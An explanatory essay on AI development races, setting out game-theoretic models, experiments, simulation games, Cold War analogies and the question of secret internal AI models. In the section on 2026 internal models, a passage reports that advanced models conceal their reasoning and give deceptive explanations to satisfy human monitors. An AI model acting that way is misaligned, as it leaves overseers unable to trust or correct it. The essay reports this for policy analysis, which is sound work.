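The number of rivals also affects speed and safety. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modeled firms that each decide once how much to invest in research. When more firms enter, each has a smaller chance of winning and invests less, but the discovery still tends to come sooner because more firms are looking for it. However, if firms gain speed by neglecting safety, extra rivals can lead each firm to take more risks.

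### Why more teams take more risks

Armstrong and colleagues showed how this could happen in their 2013 model, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

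The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. When µ is 1, the least capable team possible could therefore tie with the most capable, fully safe team by abandoning safety. When µ is 10, abandoning safety would close only a tenth of the gap.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The *enmity* between the teams, *e*, is how much a team loses when a rival wins safely instead of it. Enmity plays the same role as Roussel and colleagues' winner's advantage. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

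Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team then chooses the same level of safety and wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, there are two effects:

- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because it matters who wins only if the AI is safe. The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
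- If the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when *s* is µ/(*en*), and safety can't exceed 1, so:

*s* = min(1, µ/(*en*))

For example, if two teams have µ and *e* both at 1 and start with safety at 0.8, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so both teams cut. They stop at 0.5, where the gain has fallen to 0.005 and equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team still has an even chance of winning, so neither has gained anything from the cuts.

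With five teams, a team loses only 0.002 from the same cut in safety, because it has a one-in-five chance of being the winner whose AI goes wrong. The teams keep cutting until safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. More rivals therefore reduce each team's expected loss from recklessness, whereas in Loury's model they reduce each firm's benefit from speed.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
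|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 60% |
| µ = 0.5, *e* = 1 | 75% | 90% |

Halving enmity removes the danger completely with two teams, but not with five. Doubling the importance of skill has the same effect, because skill's importance (µ) and enmity (*e*) affect the danger only through their ratio.

In the model, even a greater fear of catastrophe can fail to keep a race safe if cutting corners brings enough speed. In the earlier examples, a safe win was worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. Rescaling those payoffs to fit the model gives an enmity of 1/(1 + *C*), or about 0.17 when *C* is 5. At that enmity, up to six teams would take no risk at all if µ were 1. But with µ at 0.1, where a little recklessness outweighs a lot of skill, even two teams would accept a 70% chance of disaster.

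The model is very simple. All teams have the same enmity, choose their level of safety once and know exactly how much risk they are taking. Only the winner can cause a disaster. Skipping precautions always makes a team faster, although in practice testing can reveal faults that would have delayed a product. The results change if teams know something about one another's capabilities.

### More firms with the same resources

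In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team brings its own capability to the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. In this model, adding firms shifts more of the total to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

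They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This is much like Tan's suicide region, except that a market can enter it just by gaining more firms.

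Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are only a few developers, although it would still slow them down.

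### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much time competition might cut from AI development. The model follows three AI companies through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and reaching the end of the period earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

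Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company knows more about controlling its AI by the time it reaches each dangerous level. Gan measures the danger by the *hazard*, the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

When the three companies race, they spend half their computing on capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. The 800-fold cut in the research share makes the takeoff less than four times as long because the companies' computing doubles every six months.

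The race differs from the common rule in two ways. First, companies compete for the prize. Each extra month of delay lowers a company's expected payoff by 0.25% because money later is worth less than money now, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning fall, so it wants at least 2.75% worth of extra safety in return. Second, each company ignores the danger it creates for its two rivals. It counts only a third of the benefit of going slower, so the total benefit has to be three times as large, or about 8.3%, before it will accept the delay.

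| What the companies take into account | Fall in cumulative hazard needed to accept another month | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and only the danger to themselves | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and the danger to all three | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and only the danger to themselves | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
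| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The contest's share of the added risk depends on whether it is removed before or after the other force, the companies' disregard for the danger to their rivals. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the full reduction. If the companies first start counting the danger to their rivals, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so removing either one first has a large effect. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction when removed first, 20% when removed second and 44% on average.

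This contest is also far from winner-take-all. The winner gets two-thirds of the companies' combined value, and each of the two losers gets a sixth. Even a company a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins only 55% of the time. Companies could therefore race very hard when the losers keep some of the value, as long as a lead improves the odds of winning.

The *decisiveness* of the contest is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If decisiveness were half as large, racing companies would finish in 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as large, they would put as much computing as they could into capability, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance of catastrophe.

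Having more companies would also speed up development and raise the risk. Two would take about 28 months, with a 53% risk, while four would take less than 15, with an 81% risk. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company adds its own danger instead, a new rival may lead the others to slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

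Companies offset part of the benefit of extra safety work by going faster. If all three companies had to raise the share of computing they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

Restraint by a single company has a limited effect too. If one company cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is just over a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. If the prize is small compared with what every company keeps anyway, rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, competitors respond to a convincing commitment to safety by slowing down.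 Whether one cautious company makes the others more cautious therefore depends on market details that nobody has measured.

Gan describes his numbers as an illustration. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, and set the decisiveness of the contest to produce that result. Because these figures are inputs, the model can't show that competition produces an 18-month takeoff, only how much longer the takeoff might be under a common rule. If the takeoff at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, no level of decisiveness would make companies spend half their computing on capability research.

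The gap also depends on safety knowledge growing over time. If companies learned nothing about safety by waiting, a delay would only expose them to danger for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. The rule is also an extreme case, since few governments would agree to wait almost six years. If the rule could add at most 12 months, the takeoff would last 30 months and the risk would be 47%.

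### When racing and pacing are both stable

In Gan's model, companies choose a pace at the start and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment in response to each other. Dario Amodei had just called on AI companies to "pace the frontier". *Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, and Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

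In this model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate as researchers learn more about alignment or institutions become better prepared. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

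Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety progress, where the fastest possible development has a speed of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, both move faster by 1 − *g*, and each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). But if a firm's rival will race anyway, racing adds (1 − *g*)α to the firm's profit growth, because the rival's progress harms it whether or not it races.

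These two amounts divide the possible levels of danger into three ranges. Danger here means the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises the risk firms run if they start at the safety threshold and race for ever.

| Effective hazard of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

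When the hazard is low, a firm that races does at least as well as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. Both firms prefer racing to pacing, so no arrangement to pace will last. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant full-speed racing by both firms can't last.

In one of their examples, Fudenberg and Koh set the effective hazard at 0.9, between the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1 that result when α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. If the firms start level at the safety threshold, each gets 0.40 if both pace for ever and about 0.345 if both race for ever, so both prefer to pace. But if one firm is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival races regardless, it gets a short safe period, loses its lead and then faces the same dangerous race as before. Its payoff is then about 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from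 the start.

The two firms are therefore in a trust dilemma. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. The two cut-offs differ by (1 − *g*)β, so the range in which firms can get stuck in an unwanted race is wider when a rival's progress reduces their profits more.

Pacing may still require the leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, and the leader may have to wait for it. Firms may also start pacing too late, because if they are already far above the safety threshold, they would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up.

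The model makes simplifying assumptions that could change these results. It has only two firms, and safety progresses at the same speed however much they spend on it. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily. The firms in the model also see each other's progress immediately, and hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

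### Playing the race in an experiment

These models assume that players calculate carefully. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a large population of players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. In this model, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development but may end in a setback that wipes out the player's gains.

When the prize is close and much larger than anything players earn on the way, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones only if the risk of a setback is below 33%. But unsafe play spreads whenever the risk is below about 78%, because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. Between those levels, players end up unsafe even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

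In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that players in the same game were less reckless when a few of them had many competitors and most had only a few. Spreading the competitors evenly made almost no difference. Real technology markets are uneven in this way, so a model in which everyone competes with everyone may exaggerate the problem.

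In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a similar game in pairs, as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

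The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

At the two higher risk levels, a player with a Safe partner would average fewer points by playing Unsafe than by playing Safe. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe partner would get nearly 122 points without a setback, but the chance of one would reduce the average to 49 at the 60% level and 12 at the 90% level. Playing Safe was also risky, because a player who always chose Safe against an Unsafe partner would finish with only about 5 points.

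Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference, and participants often chose Unsafe even at the 90% level. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices, but found that they didn't.

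In regressions covering 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and did not reach it in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern weakened or reversed. Earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, give the idea some more support, because people often took greater risks when their chance of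 winning was low or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

These patterns came from a search after the main predictions had failed, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. Every participant also had a rival, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful if they thought their rival would cause the disaster anyway. The experiment gives some reason to think people match a rival's recklessness, but it doesn't test how they respond to the shared danger that models of AI races are mainly about.

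### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, gives players many more choices. Usually two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, the teams divide their research among possible technologies and choose up to two policy actions, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the results. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

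*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The companies in these games usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own decisions. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. Neither the patent models nor the experiment allowed this response, since their laggards could only give up, try harder or take more risks with their own technology. Players also made international agreements in many games, though these were not always robust.

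The evidence comes from structured interviews in which the game's three senior facilitators recalled games they had run. They had no comparison group, and they had designed the game to resemble a race and to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI. Races were therefore unsurprising, and they are weak evidence of how likely a real one is. The players' behavior once they were racing is more informative, because they were free to invent their own policy actions and chose to neglect safety and attack the leader.

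## Does secrecy make a race more dangerous?

In most of the models so far, rivals can see each other's progress. Real companies and governments hide much from one another, and the effect on danger depends on what they hide. A developer can conceal that a programme exists, how capable it is, how it works or how safe it is.

| What a developer hides | How hiding it can help | How hiding it can hurt |
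|---|---|---|
| That a programme exists | Rivals have nothing to react to | A country without a programme can't easily prove it |
| How capable it is | A close rival doesn't know that a last sprint could win | A distant rival may race out of fear |
| How it works | Rivals can't copy it | Each rival can still hope to pull ahead |
| How safe it is | Attackers learn less about weak points | Nobody else learns from its accidents |

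South Africa shows how the first kind of secrecy can keep the peace. It built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without testing or announcing any. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its rivals didn't start programmes of their own because they didn't know how far behind they were.

Safety information differs from other information because a catastrophe would hurt everyone, so a developer has reason to want its rivals to use the best precautions it has found. But even safety information can help competitors. For example, if a company announces six months of testing, its competitors learn how long they have to catch up.

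### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues were the first to work out how knowledge of capability affects an AI race. In their model, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins. When two teams compete with enmity (*e*) at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 (µ = 2), both choose full safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's. The risk of disaster is then zero.

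If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, a weak team realises that it is probably behind and takes more risks. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at *x*/2. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. The gain is worth 0.01 times the team's safety level, and the loss is 0.01 times its chance of winning anyway, which is *x*/2. The two balance when safety is *x*/2. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 1.33. Its safety therefore averages 0.67, and the risk is about 33%.

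If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 that chose a safety level above 0.3 could lose to a laggard that dropped nearly all its precautions. The lead is large enough for full safety only a quarter of the time, and the overall risk is about 42%.

| Chance of disaster with two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
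|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When skill matters more (µ = 4), both risks fall, but the risk under public information falls more slowly. A dangerous race under private information requires two weak teams, because a strong team would be careful, while under public information it requires only that two teams be close in skill, however strong they are.

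The order reverses in the last row, where there is less enmity, because a team that can see it is well behind may stay safe and accept defeat, while a team that can't see this may still take risks to win.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when teams have private information. With µ at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

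The zeros in the table are a weak argument for secrecy because they apply only when companies don't know their own capability. Companies now measure how each new model improves on the last, so their choice is between the second and third columns. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, a factor their model leaves out.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

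In that model the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95% chance when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

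Disclosure then gives both states less reason to cut corners if it shows that they are far apart, and more if it shows that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their worked example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes when *m* is 6. Even above that point, the extra danger may be small. At the limit, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% for these values, whether capabilities are public or private.

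As decisiveness falls, danger drops faster in the public case than in the private one, because the danger in the public case comes from states that are nearly level. If one of these states cuts safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about five percentage points when *m* is 20, but by only one when *m* is 4. The cut therefore soon stops being worthwhile for either state as *m* falls. In the private case, much of the danger comes from weak states that assume they are behind, and a modest fall in decisiveness changes their behaviour less.

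Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching among many ideas. If they are right, disclosure would be safest early on and most dangerous near the end, when everybody knows what to build and only needs to build it faster.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", though they had produced very few. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped that if Americans believed they were far behind, they would give up the contest and yield to Soviet demands.

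The United States built missiles while overestimating how many the Soviet Union had. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. American spy planes had found no such force, but they had photographed only part of the country. Satellites photographed much of the rest from August 1960 onward. When US intelligence corrected its estimates in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

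Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how private information can drive a race when a state thinks it is far behind. They suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. That is hard to believe. The United States was richer, had the engineers it needed and feared a surprise attack, so proof of hundreds of Soviet missiles might well have made it build faster. Sputnik was a public demonstration, and Washington responded by hurrying its own satellite into orbit within four months. (In the model, Sputnik counts as a close race, where disclosure does intensify competition.)

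Neither side became more restrained once it knew the United States was ahead. The Americans kept building long afterward and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. In October 1961 they publicly revealed how large their advantage was, and a year later Khrushchev was secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians explain this partly as an attempt to make up for having so few missiles that could reach America from the Soviet Union. So a laggard that learns how far behind it is may look for a shortcut instead of giving up.

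### A rival that had stopped

Khrushchev persuaded the Americans that he had missiles he didn't have. When the Americans later gave up biological weapons, many Soviet officials didn't believe they had.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1972 treaty that bans them. The treaty did not require routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research and came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of the work took place in closed cities, which most maps left out and even Soviet citizens could not freely enter. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said they put performance before safety partly because the United States might catch up.

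Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had thought the American renunciation was a sham. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991 and finding no weapons work. The United States may have helped create the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Moscow false information about a secret biological programme.

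This belief can't fully explain the Soviet effort, because the military also wanted the weapons and a large network of institutes depended on the money. But it gave people who might have had doubts a reason to carry on, and the Americans had no easy way to disprove it. Showing visitors an empty laboratory didn't prove that there wasn't another one elsewhere. Soviet officials had also hidden their own weapons work behind civilian research, so they knew how easy it was to hide.

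Secrecy also hid the programme's accidents. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and didn't admit the truth until 1992, so other laboratories handling the same bacteria couldn't learn what had gone wrong.

### Finding out too late

The Soviet and American governments each took years to learn what the other was doing. Even a much shorter delay can undo a slowdown that both sides want. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, each firm deploys its progress after a fixed delay. Until then, the progress is hidden from the rival, earns no money and creates no danger.

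A firm that has promised to pace can use this lag to race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − *g*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress. The rival can't catch up, because both are now going as fast as they can.

With the values from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold), pacing for ever is worth 0.40 to each firm. Breaking the promise is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.395 if it notices after a lag of 0.5, and 0.410 after a lag of 1. Pacing can therefore last only if the lag is below about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary, so these lags can't be converted into months.

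The lag that firms can tolerate depends heavily on the danger. At a hazard of 0.6, it falls to about 0.09. Below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is, because firms do better by racing. At 1 or above, pacing can work with any lag, because the danger alone deters a secret sprint. Fudenberg and Koh point out that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the lag.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop for good but can't slow down. It begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

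In a model with two firms, if each learns immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite level of technology. Beyond that level, each firm would rather stop if its rival has, so either can end the race by stopping first. If the news travels very slowly, the first firm to stop loses ground in the meantime, so the race may never end, which in this model makes disaster certain. Faster news rules out an endless race, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, so development goes somewhat too far.

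These results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for some chance that the rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, even rational firms race until disaster. When that trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. In between, they may stop immediately or race for ever, depending on what each expects the other to do.

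In this middle range, slightly better monitoring can make firms less likely to stop. A firm that expects to learn fairly soon whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation instead of stopping on trust, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Very fast monitoring solves this problem because a firm that stops first loses almost nothing before its rival follows. A government could therefore get less restraint from a mediocre monitoring system than from none.

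### What the companies kept inside in 2026

AI companies have always released models some time after training them. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model had already helped prove hundreds of other results, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

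That month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a growing gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Business Today's summary of the report, *'Stop training new models'*, describes the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. Researchers had found no reliable way to control the models' behaviour in internal tests, and some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models.

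None of these accounts gives the gap in months or test scores, and the sources are anonymous. The proofs are firmer evidence because outsiders can check them without access to the model. Every rival also learned from them that such a model was possible, but not how to build one. In that respect the proofs resemble Sputnik. A competitor that had doubted whether AI could do such work now has a reason to invest more.

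The companies may not know how safe their own models are either. Yeni Şafak reports that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning and give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. A company in that position couldn't reassure a rival about safety even if it published everything it knew. Unreleased models can also cause harm outside the company. Business Today reports that Mills links them to major safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

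The gap between the models companies have and the models they release may widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Keeping them internal would speed up a company's own research and stop competitors from distilling them. One researcher expected companies to train a large model, never release it and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The need for revenue, leaks by employees and a habit of boasting all work against secrecy. The views of 20 researchers can't settle what companies will do, but they show that people in the field take the possibility of unreleased models seriously.

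*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems AI companies have, what those systems can do or how the companies use them. Regulators can't demand the right information unless they already know there is something to ask about. Rules often exempt research but cover deployment, and it is also unclear which category applies to a model that a company uses every day to write its own code.

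*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of their internal models. Some of this could go into public documents and the rest into private reports to regulators, which would keep sensitive details from competitors. But private reports do little to reassure competitors, who can't read them, and even less to reassure foreign governments.

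Amodei has proposed that a company should have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a new model to help develop a stronger one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) would add the condition that the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Both rules would slow the leader down, but only Patel's would show rivals the model before it could help develop its successor, which is the kind of delay that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's work. However, Patel's rule would require companies either to release models that some of their own employees think are too dangerous to release or to stop using them for research.

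### If every lab published everything

Patel's rule would reveal what a model can do, but not how its makers built it. Gan considers a much more open arrangement, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. In his model, this slows the three racing labs to the same pace as a common rule on research would.

Sharing discoveries makes the race less dangerous in two ways. First, every discovery immediately helps all three labs, so none can get ahead and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it does. Second, each lab's research moves all three forward together, so its own work accounts for a third of both the benefit of speed and the danger. It therefore no longer has a reason to count the benefit in full and the danger only in part.

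This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public knowledge is most dangerous when teams are equally capable. But in their model, teams know only how capable their rivals are, and any team can still win by cutting corners. In Gan's model, labs also keep sharing their methods, so no lab gets ahead by cutting corners.

Gan gives three reasons why publication would fall short in practice. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, a lab can keep some of its research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. Any of these gives labs a reason to speed up again. Publication would also need enforcement, because a lab that read everyone else's findings and withheld its own would benefit from both openness and secrecy. Gan's model considers only the danger of losing control over AI, so it omits criminals or terrorists who might use the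 published findings.

Even if labs published everything, they wouldn't be equal if one had far more chips. Gan's hypothetical labs have the same computing power, but a real lab with ten times as much as its rivals could do more with the same published method.

### Reassuring a rival without helping it

A country that wants to show it is holding back has to reveal information that may help its rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, think this is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they threaten its security.

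The Soviet Union faced a choice between secrecy and openness in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries let each other photograph their territory from the air. Soviet leaders rejected the plan as spying. Had they accepted, Americans might never have feared a missile gap. But the photographs would also have shown the United States how few missiles the Soviets had and where to target them.

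An AI developer faces a similar problem if proving that it is careful reveals its methods. In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, with *e* at 1, a leader with a lead of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. Suppose it lets its rival's inspectors in to check its safety, and they learn enough about its technology to halve the lead. The leader now has to cut its safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead, which raises the risk to 60%. Such a leak narrows the lead without ending the competition, so it can be more dangerous than either keeping the method secret or sharing all future findings as well.

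Companies already make this trade-off, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Katzke and Futerman think the problem is easier to solve for superintelligence than for AI in general. They draw on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that states accept inspections most readily when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't yet part of ordinary economic and military life. Most AI meets neither condition. A superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before anyone had built it. A state could also keep its largest training centres away from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors at the training centres would learn little about the military systems.

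The events of 2026 make the first part of this argument less convincing. A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what it is running, and the same chips can serve customers one week and train a secret model the next. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

They also doubt that a leader could protect itself through better secrecy. Rivals who can spy on the project can steal its results and keep up, while rivals who can't may fear the worst and attack before it is finished. Strict security could make such an attack easier by concentrating the work in a few places, and it might drive away some of the best researchers. It also wouldn't completely hide so large a project. Much like the Americans assessing Soviet missiles in 1958, rivals would probably know that something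 very large was under way but not how close it was to success.

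## Are AI companies competing for a single prize?

### Founded to stop somebody else

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop advanced AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later he sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", according to The Verge's (2026) list of exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A future in which many people shared such AI seemed safest to Altman. But to share it, the laboratory would have to build it before anyone who wanted to keep it for themselves.

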